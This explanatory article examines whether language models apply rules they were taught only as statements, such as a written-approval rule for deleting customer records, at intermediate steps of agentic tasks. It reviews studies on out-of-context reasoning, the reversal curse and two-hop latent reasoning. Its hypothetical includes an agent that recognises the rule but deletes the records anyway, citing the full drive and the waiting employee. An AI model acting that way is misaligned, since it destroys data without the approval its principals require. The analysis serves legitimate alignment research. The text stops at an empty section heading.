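# Do language models apply rules they were taught as statements while working through a task?

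## The question, and what applying a rule partway through a task involves

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The companies that turn these networks into assistants write rules for how the assistants should behave and train the networks partly on text that states and explains those rules. Many assistants now work as agents, running commands, opening files and sending messages, often through dozens of steps with nobody checking each one. A rule can then become relevant at an *intermediate step*, one that arises during the task and is not named in the request. Does a model apply a rule at such a step if it learned the rule only as a statement? Few researchers have tested exactly this, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on related questions.

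### Where written rules enter training

Developers train language models in stages. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a very large collection of web pages, books and code. After each prediction, the developer adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. Some developers add midtraining, which repeats this process on a smaller, more deliberately chosen body of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations, training it to imitate sample conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer would like. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or works through its own tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the results, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

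A written rule can come in at any of these stages. In pretraining and midtraining it can appear as prose, such as an article that states the rule or a memo that gives the reasons for it. A *stated rule* is a rule that reaches the model this way, as a sentence or a description, without examples of anyone following it. A *demonstration* is a training example that shows the rule being followed in a particular case. It need not contain the rule's wording, which may only have guided whoever wrote the example. In reinforcement learning the wording may appear in the grader's instructions, while only the score affects the model. So a model can come to behave as a rule requires without ever processing the rule's text, and it can also process the text thousands of times without seeing an example of the rule being followed.

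### Two model specs

A *model spec* is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. Root rules have the highest authority, and neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override them. Guidelines have the lowest, and the context of a conversation can override them implicitly. Two of the root rules concern agents. One limits an agent to a scope of action that it and the user have agreed on. The other requires it to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and includes deleting files on a user's computer as an example. OpenAI added both rules in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and has revised the document several times since, including in August 2026.

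In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's spec for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, keep a small set of absolute prohibitions, and try to explain any rules they set. They worry that a model may learn the wrong lesson from an unexplained rule. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when that does not serve the person, might learn more generally to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. They would like Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rule they might have written. This makes it harder to measure whether a model applies stated rules, because a model that works out the right action from general considerations has not necessarily used one.

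OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as an interface and leaves out the training recipe for any particular behaviour, so an outsider cannot tell from the spec whether a model was taught a given rule as a statement, through demonstrations or through scores. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) gives more detail. It lists four kinds of training data that Claude models generate from the constitution: material that helps a model learn and understand the document, conversations to which it might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Only the first kind comes close to a stated rule in the strict sense. Because a production model is trained on all four, its good behaviour is weak evidence about what the statements achieved alone.

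Both companies admit that their models can behave differently from what the text says. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training can never cover every situation and that models may generalise in ways nobody intended.

### A folder of customer records

Suppose a company's assistant has learned the rule "do not delete customer records without written approval". An employee asks it to free 40 GB on a server. The work might go like this:

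1. The agent checks disk usage and finds the drive nearly full.
2. It lists the largest folders. One of them, archive_07, takes up 46 GB, and nobody has opened it in two years.
3. It opens the folder's manifest, a file that lists the contents, and the manifest shows that archive_07 holds customer records.

Deleting the folder would now finish the job. The request didn't mention customers, records or approval, and the rule wasn't relevant to anything the agent was doing until the manifest appeared.

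The reasoning that should stop the deletion combines two premises. Archive_07 is a set of customer records, and deleting a set of customer records needs written approval. Therefore, deleting archive_07 needs written approval. The model gets the first premise from the manifest during the task and the second from training, and it needs both to reach the conclusion.

The server task is harder than a direct question such as "May you delete customer records without written approval?" That question supplies the category, the action and the condition in nearly the same words as the training text, so the model only has to complete a familiar sentence. A somewhat harder version would show the model the manifest and ask, "May you delete archive_07?" Answering that requires the composition, but the word "may" signals that permission is at issue. In the server task, nobody mentions permission, and everything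 in the request favors deleting large old folders.

OpenAI's published spec includes both kinds of case. In one example, the user names the risky action by asking the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the approved response proposes archiving them instead. In another, the danger arises at an intermediate step, as it does with archive_07. A user asks about eligibility for a tax credit and gives a social security number. While searching, the assistant finds a page that recommends a web address containing the number, and the approved response is to keep looking for a legitimate source.

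### Recall, recognition and compliance

Applying the rule to archive_07 involves *recall* (being able to state the rule), *recognition* (noticing that the current step falls under it) and *compliance* (acting as it requires). Any one of these can fail while the other two succeed.

In the server task, recognition is the step most likely to fail. The model can recite the rule correctly when asked, and it would wait for approval if someone pointed out that the rule covers the folder, but it keeps treating archive_07 as old data taking up space. This is presumably less likely if the manifest has a line reading "customer records, 2019–2023", which shares words with the rule, than if it lists column names such as client_id and invoice_date, which the model has to connect to the rule itself.

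The model must also recognise that the rule is addressed to it. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Taken out of context* with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but he does nothing about it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a training document may describe what "the company's assistant" does with customer records, and a model could learn this as a fact about some assistant without recognising that it is the assistant described.

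Compliance fails when the model recognizes that a rule applies but breaks it anyway. It might write that the folder contains customer records and that policy requires written approval, then delete the folder without approval, citing the nearly full drive and the waiting employee. OpenAI's rule about agreed scope addresses this kind of excuse by making no exception for actions that seem to be in the user's interest.

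Recall can fail while the other two remain intact. A model fine-tuned on many demonstrations of agents pausing over customer data might pause at archive_07 and wait for a signed approval, yet give a wrong answer when asked what the policy is, because it has learned a habit that it cannot put into words. Recall can also fail in part. If the model has forgotten that the approval must be written, it will accept a casual "sure, go ahead" in the chat and delete the folder while appearing to follow the policy.

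A researcher can try to find the point of failure by asking the model for the rule in one session, asking whether any rule covers archive_07 in another, and letting it work uninterrupted in a third. The second question prompts the model to look for a rule, so a model that answers it correctly may still miss the case when working unprompted.

### A rule in the weights and a rule in the prompt

The company could also paste the rule into the prompt, the text that the model receives at the start of the task. The network could then relate the manifest directly to the text of the rule. If the rule is only in the weights, something in the manifest has to bring its content out of the same billions of numbers that encode everything else the model learned.

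Berglund and colleagues define *out-of-context reasoning* as the ability to use information from training that is absent from the prompt. They call it sophisticated when a training document d influences the model's output on a prompt x and the connection between d and x is not obvious. In the server task, x is the session up to and including the manifest, and d is a memo stating the rule.

A model can store a training document in its weights in surprising detail. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce at length a document about its values that was not in its prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document had been part of training. The constitution that Anthropic later published was more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt. The episode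 is good evidence that the model could recall the document, but it doesn't show whether the model would connect a passage from it with a manifest in the middle of a clean-up job.

On long tasks, a rule given in a prompt can be lost. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, the system shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant material. An instruction the user gave at the beginning may therefore be gone by step forty, whereas a rule in the model's weights cannot be lost this way.

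### Written and latent reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. *Latent reasoning* happens inside the network with nothing written out. A model can use its chain of thought to write down a rule stored in its weights. Once it has written "customer records need written approval", the sentence is part of the text it is working from, and the remaining inference is as easy as if the company had put the rule in the prompt. Deliberative alignment uses this by training models to recall the relevant parts of a spec in their chain of thought and reason from them. Without a chain of thought, the network must both retrieve the rule and combine it with the manifest before it produces the first token of its next command.

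Even when the model writes out its reasoning, part of the process stays latent, because the model has to start writing about the rule when nothing on the page refers to it. An agent can reason carefully for a page about compression ratios and disk quotas and never mention approval.

Berglund and colleagues did not allow a chain of thought in their tests, partly because the dangers they had in mind are easier to avoid when people can monitor a model's written thinking. Their task was therefore harder than the one many of today's agents face. OpenAI hides some of its commercial models' chains of thought from users and developers, who see summaries at most, so outsiders often have little to go on besides the model's actions.

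### What a correct action shows

If the agent stops at archive_07 and asks for written approval, it may have used the rule. It could just as well have learned from pretraining to be cautious, as system administrators are, about deleting things it cannot restore, or it may be repeating a demonstration that closely resembled this case. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictitious chatbot, Pangolin, that answers in German. A model can produce the same German reply because the prompt contains the instruction, because it memorised a training example that matches the prompt exactly, or because it combined information from separate documents about the chatbot. OpenAI makes a related observation about its own training, that a model can give the right outputs for unintended reasons.

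Measuring the rule's effect requires comparing two models that are identical except that only one was trained on the rule. Let p₁ be the share of runs in which the model trained on the rule stops for approval, and p₀ the share in which the other model does. The effect of the rule is p₁ − p₀. If the first model stops in 90 percent of runs and the second in 85 percent, the rule accounts for only 5 of the 90 percentage points.

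What the agent does with folders the rule does not cover also matters. An agent that requests written approval even before clearing a browser cache will protect archive_07 without having recognised that the rule applies to it. OpenAI counts that behaviour as a fault too, reasoning that constant requests for confirmation teach users to approve without reading.

An untrained twin is hard to find for real specs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both dedicated their documents to the public domain, and discussion of them can end up in the pretraining data of other companies' models. Much of what the rules require is also common sense, so p₀ starts high. An invented rule avoids both problems. If the training documents state that folders with names ending in 7 need approval from the records office, a model that wasn't trained on them would almost never ask that office about archive_07.

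## Models trained from scratch on invented biographies

Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tested models on invented facts. When a commercial model gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have extracted the answer from a biography, or it may have seen the same question and answer on the web. Allen-Zhu and Li ruled out the second explanation by training small models from scratch on text about invented people. The text contains birthdays and employers, but nothing about how a model should behave. The experiments are still relevant to stated rules because they separate storing a sentence from being able to use what it says.

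### A hundred thousand people with six attributes

The main dataset describes 100,000 people. Each has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. A program drew the first five independently at random, so a model cannot guess one from another. The employer determines the sixth. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, and the program chose the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park.

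Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on everyone's biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which city Anya was born in. They tested it on the same questions about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the model what the questions mean and what form an answer takes, so confusion about the task could not explain a wrong answer. Most of their models had 124 million weights and the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

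### Why one biography is not enough

In the simplest version of the dataset, each person has one biography and the six sentences always come in the same order. The model memorised this text almost perfectly, correctly predicting the first token of each attribute more than 99 percent of the time. After fine-tuning on half of the people, it could answer nearly every question about them, but its average accuracy on the other half was 9.7 percent. A model more than five times as large, which had read each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

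Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. Rewording alone gave 41 percent, and shuffling the same six sentences into five different orders gave 70 percent. One biography per person, with its sentences in random order, gave only 4.4 percent, so the benefit came from seeing the same person's facts in several arrangements.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. As the model read a biography, they checked just before each attribute which attributes a probe could already predict. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was right about 2 percent of the time until the word immediately before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had apparently learned something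 like "the person with this birthday, this university and this major works for Meta". A question about Anya's employer gives only her name, but the model had tied the employer to those other details. Birth dates were a partial exception. The model answered 33 percent of those questions correctly, because the birth date always came directly after the name.

In the model trained on five varied biographies, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them, so the model had attached the facts to the name. A further test gave the model only a name, and the accuracy of these probes closely tracked the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's answers across datasets. If a model had not attached a fact to the name during pretraining, fine-tuning didn't make it do so.

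Not every fact has to appear in several wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data with five varied biographies each and left the original people with one. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their biographies had not changed. Presumably the model learned from the celebrities to connect the facts in a biography to the person named. Adding general text about other subjects did not have this effect.

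Training on biographies and questions together from the start also worked, with 86.6 percent accuracy on people whose questions were left out of training, even when each person had only one biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student studying past exam papers, because the model first learned facts from the questions and later connected them with the biographies. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), which uses a similar set of 10,000 people, also says that two-stage training encourages memorisation, while mixed training teaches knowledge.

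However, mixing biographies with questions and answers can reduce accuracy on the biographies. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained a model with 35 million weights on 15,000 invented people. When trained on biographies alone, the model correctly completed 83.8 percent of the facts in a biography. When they added questions and answers about the same facts, this fell to 18.8 percent, while accuracy on the questions was close to 100 percent. The two formats took up separate parts of the network's limited capacity instead of sharing it. Howe and Wingate chose enough people to strain a model of that size, so a larger model might have room for both.

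### Computing something from a stored fact

Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, also by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), studies *knowledge manipulation*, which means computing something from a stored fact rather than repeating it. For the hardest tasks, they started with models trained on five varied biographies of each person. These models could give almost every birth date and 98 percent of majors when asked, so missing facts could not explain their failures on these tasks.

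Even when the task was only retrieval, a model that could give Anya's full birth date could fail when asked for just the year. The biographies write dates with the year last, and the model apparently needed to produce the month and day before it could produce the year. Order also mattered when a question asked for two facts. If every biography named the employer before the employer's city, the model could answer a question that asked for them in that order, but its accuracy fell sharply when the question asked for the city first.

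*Classification* required sorting a fact into a category, for example by saying whether Anya was born in an even month. After fine-tuning on questions about 10,000 people, the model answered correctly for other people 76 percent of the time. It needed questions about 50,000 people to reach 95 percent, even though there are only twelve months to sort.

The model had more trouble with questions about majors. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. After training on questions about 50,000 people, the model could state the score of a person's major 91.7 percent of the time. It was only 31.6 percent accurate when asked for the remainder after dividing the score by five, which sorts the majors into five groups, so guessing would score 20 percent. The model learned to attach a new label to a stored fact far more easily than it learned to classify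 that fact.

*Comparison* required relating facts about two people, such as saying whose major was luckier. The table gives accuracy on new people after fine-tuning on 50,000 others. In the last two columns, half of the training answers included a very short chain of thought, stating the relevant facts before the result, as in "Communications; Music" followed by the difference between the two majors' scores.

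| Task | Guessing | Direct answer, trained on direct answers only | Direct answer, trained on both kinds | Fact written first, trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd birth month | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Later birth month | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Luckiness of major, remainder after dividing by 5 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
| Luckier major | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
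| Difference in luckiness | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

Allen-Zhu and Li then repeated the comparison tasks with a model 5.5 times as large and five million invented people, fine-tuning it on 2.5 million of them. Accuracy on the difference in luckiness was still 1.2 percent. On the simpler yes-or-no question of whose major was luckier, it reached about 70 percent. They describe performance on that question as barely better than chance even at this scale, which understates their own result, though 70 percent is low after fine-tuning on 2.5 million people.

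Models that wrote the fact first nearly solved every task in the table. Most of the remaining errors came from writing the wrong fact. If a model writes the correct fact in a fraction h of cases and guesses with success rate g in the rest, its accuracy should be about h + (1 − h)g. For odd and even months, after fine-tuning on 10,000 people, h was 91 percent and g was 50 percent, which predicts an accuracy of 95.5 percent. The measured accuracy was 94.2 percent.

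The model needed to write out the fact before answering. Training it to do so did little for answers given without that step, as the third and fourth columns show. Gains were at most a few points on these tasks, and accuracy at subtracting birth months fell from 67.2 to 63.0 percent. Training the model first on plain questions about the facts also helped little. Padding the answer with a row of dots, which gives the network more steps of computation but no content, made no noticeable difference.

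### Inverse search and the reversal curse

*Inverse search* means finding a person from their attributes. Every biography in the main dataset begins with the person's name, so a question that gives the attributes and asks for the name reverses the order of the training text. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question listed all of a person's attributes and asked only for a first name, when the biographies were varied and shuffled, and when the questions were mixed into the training data from the beginning. Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name after some of the attributes in the biographies, so that the questions followed the order of the text.

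Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same failure in pretrained models at almost the same time and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. When the description came first in training, the model could produce the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name came first, accuracy was 50 percent in the trained direction and zero in reverse, where the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Paraphrasing had made retrieval work in the biography experiments, but it didn't help here because every paraphrase kept the original order. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

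Berglund and colleagues outline a possible explanation. When a model trains on "A is B", the update changes how the network represents A so that B becomes easier to predict, but it doesn't train the network to predict A from B.

Their third experiment comes closest of these studies to testing stated rules, because it used instructions. They wrote 1,100 arbitrary pairs of questions and answers and turned each into an instruction. The training data included a demonstration for 1,000 of the pairs, but only the instruction for the other 100. One version of the instructions had the form "Answer <question> with <answer>", and the other "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". When asked the 100 questions, models from the Llama-1 family followed the first version more than 80 percent of the time and the second less than 7 percent, which was probably chance. So a model can act on an instruction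 it has only read, provided the trigger comes before the response in the instruction. However, the test repeated the trigger word for word, so the models did not have to recognise an unfamiliar case.

Later researchers have mostly confirmed the reversal curse and refined its explanation. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained T5 and Llama 2 models on 46 million Wikidata facts and found that the models were worse at inverse reasoning than at combining two relations. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even when models train on the entire internet, because many facts appear rarely. They reduced it by also training on reversed text that kept names intact. According to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), the cause is word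 order, and models do understand inverse relations. Training on both orders largely removed the failure.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested a more recent model, Gemma 3 with four billion weights. Under standard training, its accuracy on reversed facts was still near zero. Accuracy improved, reaching 45 percent on the invented celebrities, when they hid parts of each fact and trained the model to restore them. It went back to zero if the training never required the model to restore the first-named person or thing. Inside the network, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two separate facts. The model seems to have stored the reversed fact as a second entry without learning that the two are equivalent.

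A model should not reverse every rule it learns. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, "customer records need written approval" does not imply that everything that needs written approval is a customer record.

### Newer and larger models

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4, in the summer of 2023. They chose real people whose birth dates GPT-4 could give correctly and asked it to say, without explanation, which of two was born earlier. It was right 71.1 percent of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3 percent for those born between 1900 and 1910, where guessing would have given 54.5 percent. They suggest that the amount of training data explains the difference, though closer dates may just be harder to compare. Given a sentence from *Pride and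 Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next one 65.9 percent of the time and the previous one 0.8 percent of the time. GPT-4 and Llama 3 still got individual questions wrong in May 2024. The models tested are now several generations old.

In a much larger study of more recent models, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. With reasoning, the models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. So large commercial models can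 also store a statement without being able to use it, though the gap is far smaller than in the experiments with single biographies.

Calderon and colleagues also found that the models were worse at answering reversed questions than direct ones, but no worse when picking the answer from a list. The models had learned the connection and could use it in reverse when something in the prompt suggested it.

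*Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes the benefits of written reasoning mostly to better recall of single facts, not to splitting questions into steps. According to the paper, writing down related facts helps the model recall the right one, and the extra tokens also give the network room for latent computation. The second effect differs from what Allen-Zhu and Li saw when they padded answers with dots, perhaps because their models were small and had no general training. False facts in the reasoning also made the final answer less accurate.

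Architecture also affects how severe the weakness is. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that Canon layers, small components that mix information between neighbouring tokens, improve knowledge manipulation. The 2023 failures are therefore not evidence of a fixed limit on language models. But Calderon and colleagues tested recall, not classification or comparison, so their results do not show how well recent models judge a stored fact without writing it down.

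### From "T is good" to a rule

Allen-Zhu and Li describe a simple form of manipulation. A model is trained on the statement that person A's attribute is T and, separately, on the statement that T is good. It should then be able to infer that A's attribute is good. Replacing "good" with "needs written approval" gives the inference about archive_07. If models could not combine the two premises without writing down the first, an agent that acted without reasoning would often break rules it could recite.

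In the biography experiments, the model had to retrieve the first premise, Anya's major, from its weights before it could judge it, whereas the manifest in the server task states the first premise. This weakens the comparison, because models handle information in the prompt much better, as Allen-Zhu and Li stress. GPT-4, for example, could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing the sum. Once the agent has read "customer records", the remaining step is closer to retrieving a fact about customer records, and even the small models retrieved facts well after varied training.

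The second premise differs as well. The training text never stated that communications is a lucky major or that October is an even month. The models had to infer these categories from answers about thousands of people, so they learned the facts from statements but the norm only from demonstrations. The low scores on majors show how hard it was to learn a hidden classification of stored facts, and a model trained on text that stated the classification might have done better.

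The analogy holds best when an agent has to remember both premises. Suppose a company's rule forbids sending staff data to suppliers based outside the European Union, and halfway through a task the agent is about to upload a payroll file to a supplier that the task identifies only by name. Both the rule and the supplier's location are stored in the agent's weights. The next section covers questions that need two stored facts, but the biography results already suggest that the agent would do better if it wrote down the supplier's country before deciding. In the experiments, a special marker told the model when to write the fact first, and every question named the judgement to be made. The agent would have neither cue, so it would have to think of the supplier's location unprompted, in the middle of another task.

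The results on storage and word order apply more directly to how developers write rules, although none of these researchers tested a safety rule. If a handbook always puts the approval requirement after the same three paragraphs, a model could associate it with those paragraphs instead of with customer records, just as the small models associated Anya's employer with her birthday and university. The rule "get written approval before deleting customer records" puts the response before the trigger, which is the order that failed in the instruction experiment. In the server task, the agent encounters the customer records first and has to recall the approval requirement from them.

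## Two-step questions about facts learned separately

An agent about to send a payroll file to a supplier may have to recall where the supplier is based, and then recall a rule about suppliers there. Researchers study this kind of chained recall with *two-hop questions*, which need two facts joined through a middle term that the question does not name. In "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", the middle term is John Lennon, who performed the song and whose spouse was Yoko Ono.

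In symbols, the two facts are (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃), where each e is a person or thing and each r is a relation such as "spouse". The question gives e₁, r₁ and r₂ and asks for e₃, so the model has to find e₂. It can write "John Lennon" in a chain of thought and continue from there, but without a chain of thought it has to do both steps inside the network.

### Shortcuts and memorised answers

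A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. Many web pages mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so a model could have learned to connect them directly. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such cases from a set of 82,020 two-hop questions. They gave each model the incomplete prompts "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of *Imagine* is", and dropped the question if either prompt produced "Yoko Ono".

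This filter catches guesses based on fame or a strong association, but it can't show whether the pretraining text contained the full two-hop fact. Searching a whole pretraining corpus for such text is difficult. Inventing the facts avoids this problem, as with the biographies.

### 693 invented couples

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on facts about fictional people. They generated 693 triplets, each linking a person, the person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts in a triplet always appeared in separate training examples, and each question-and-answer pair came in 30 paraphrases.

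For 450 triplets, the "demonstrated" set, the training data also contained the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and with a chain of thought. These examples encouraged the models to learn a general method of combining facts. For the other 243 triplets, the "undemonstrated" set, Balesni and colleagues trained the models only on the two separate facts and used the two-hop questions as the test.

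All four models learned the separate facts and answered the test questions with good accuracy when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues also checked the probabilities the models gave to the answers. Throughout training, the correct cities were no more probable than the same cities shuffled among the questions. So 450 worked examples of combining two facts taught the models nothing they could apply to a new couple without writing out their reasoning.

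### The order of the layers

One explanation is that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes information through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B) in only one direction before producing each token. Earlier research suggests that the network stores a given fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the performer of *Imagine* is stored around layer 20 and Lennon's marriage around layer 10. By the time the network has identified Lennon, it has already passed the layers that could supply his spouse. If the model writes "Lennon", it can use those layers, because the word then enters the network at the first layer.

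Biran and colleagues found evidence for this in six pretrained models with 6.9 to 70 billion weights. They took the network's internal state at the end of "the performer of *Imagine*" and inserted it into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the state represents. In 41 to 78 percent of cases, the model named the middle term, which usually appeared in the early layers. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last word of the question. In four of the six models, the middle term appeared in later layers on average when the model answered wrongly.

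Biran and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered wrongly although it had learned both facts, and copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one so that the network could try again to retrieve a fact. For up to 66 percent of these questions, some choice of layers produced the correct answer. They searched for the best pair of layers for each question, so a practical method would do worse.

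Layer order cannot fully explain the failures on the invented couples. If the network stored facts in random layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should be about 50 percent, or higher if the network stored some facts more than once. Balesni and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They trained only the lower layers of Llama on the marriages and only a band of layers above those on the birthplaces, then trained all the layers on the two-hop examples. The correct answers became slightly more probable, but accuracy stayed near chance.

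Their second attempted fix rewarded the network during training for representing the middle term, such as Hay, at layer 10 when it processed a two-hop question. The network learned to do this for the couples in the training questions but not for the others. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this did not reward the network for using the middle term in a second lookup.

### When models do combine facts without writing

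In the same series of experiments, Llama did combine invented facts in some conditions, such as when both facts about a couple were in the same training document. Putting unrelated details between the two facts, such as the couple's heights, had little effect on accuracy. Putting facts about three other couples there lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance. Success with facts from the same document is weak evidence of two-step reasoning, because a model trained on a document that mentions both Russ and Showing can learn to connect them directly, without going through Hay.

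Llama also scored above chance when the prompt contained the facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples. In that test, it did not need to retrieve the facts from its weights.

The third success is the most informative. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama one new fact and relied on pretraining for the other. For example, they trained it on the statement that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. They repeated this with 17 small sets of facts about countries, languages and other real things. The model recalled the new facts more than 99 percent of the time and the facts from pretraining about 65 percent of the time. It answered about 20 percent of the two-step questions directly. No shortcut could have produced these answers, since nothing in pretraining connected Nadia with Scala's creator. The model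 needed both facts, so it could hardly have scored above 65 percent. It therefore seems to have combined them in a little under a third of the cases where it could have.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that models fail to combine two new facts because the middle term plays a different role in each. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the network to produce Hay as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to Hay as an input. Nothing in training forces the network to represent Hay the same way in both roles, so it may not be able to use the result of the first lookup to start the second. They leave open why models avoid this problem when one of the facts is familiar.

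### Facts that have served as a second step

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small, eight-layer transformer from scratch on random facts about 2,000 invented entities. They used 95 percent of the facts to build two-step training examples and presented the other 5 percent only as single facts. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, but at that point it could answer at most 9.2 percent of new two-step questions built from the first group. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them. It still could not answer questions built from the second group after two million training steps.

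In the trained model, the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of every fact that could come second. Training encouraged the model to store that copy only for facts that had come second in some training example. A fact that had appeared only on its own stayed in the lower layers, where the second lookup could not use it. After similarly long training, however, the model could compare the attributes of two entities even when those attributes had appeared in training only as single facts.

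In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a nearly identical design but varied the two steps separately. In the table, a fact is "used" if it appeared in two-hop training examples and "stated only" if the model saw it only on its own. The last two columns give results for the looped transformer, a modified architecture.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model, invented symbols | Looped model, invented symbols | Looped Llama-style model, real facts |
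|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Used | Perfect | 100% | 99% |
| Stated only | Used | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Used | Stated only | Near chance | 97% | 74% |
| Stated only | Stated only | Near chance | 84% | 62% |

So in the first step of a question, a standard model could use a fact it had only seen stated, but it could not do so in the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the upper layers learn single facts. When the model trains on "Hay was born in Showing", the lower layers already produce Showing, so the upper layers learn only to pass it on to the output, not to work out a birthplace from Hay. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the same single facts, presented as internal states instead of words, accuracy on the questions the model had been failing rose substantially.

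A looped transformer runs the same layers twice. The middle term found in the first pass goes back into the layers that learned the second fact, so the network doesn't need a second copy of that fact. However, the benefit may depend on how the model is trained. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies usually train models to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. When trained on every token, both a standard and a looped transformer answered almost no questions whose middle term had never appeared in a two-hop example. Zhang and Chen designed three looped models that pass the middle term to the second loop in the same form as an input word. Two of them were almost perfect when trained only on answers, but with training on every token, accuracy rose and then declined. *Is Grokking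 Worthwhile?* (2026) also cautions that a looped model that has learned to combine facts may not extend the skill to new facts as expected.

The same dependence on exposure appears in ordinary sentences. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, gave the people in a set of invented biographies friends and enemies, so that they could ask two-hop questions such as when someone's friend was born. Their models recalled about 97 percent of single facts but answered only about 1 percent of two-hop questions correctly. They then added two-hop text about some of the people to pretraining, in nine mixtures of formats. Two-hop accuracy on those people reached 76 percent at best. For people who appeared in no two-hop text, it stayed at 1 or 2 percent with every mixture. They conclude that the models had learned associations about particular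 people, not a general way to combine facts.

These findings probably explain the success with Scala. Pretraining text contains many sentences that mention a language indirectly and then state a fact about it, such as "the language behind Apache Spark was created by Martin Odersky". Facts about Scala had therefore probably been used as a second step many times in training, while the birthplaces of the undemonstrated spouses never had. This is an inference, since nobody has checked how often each fact appears in that role in Llama's pretraining data.

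### Newer and larger models

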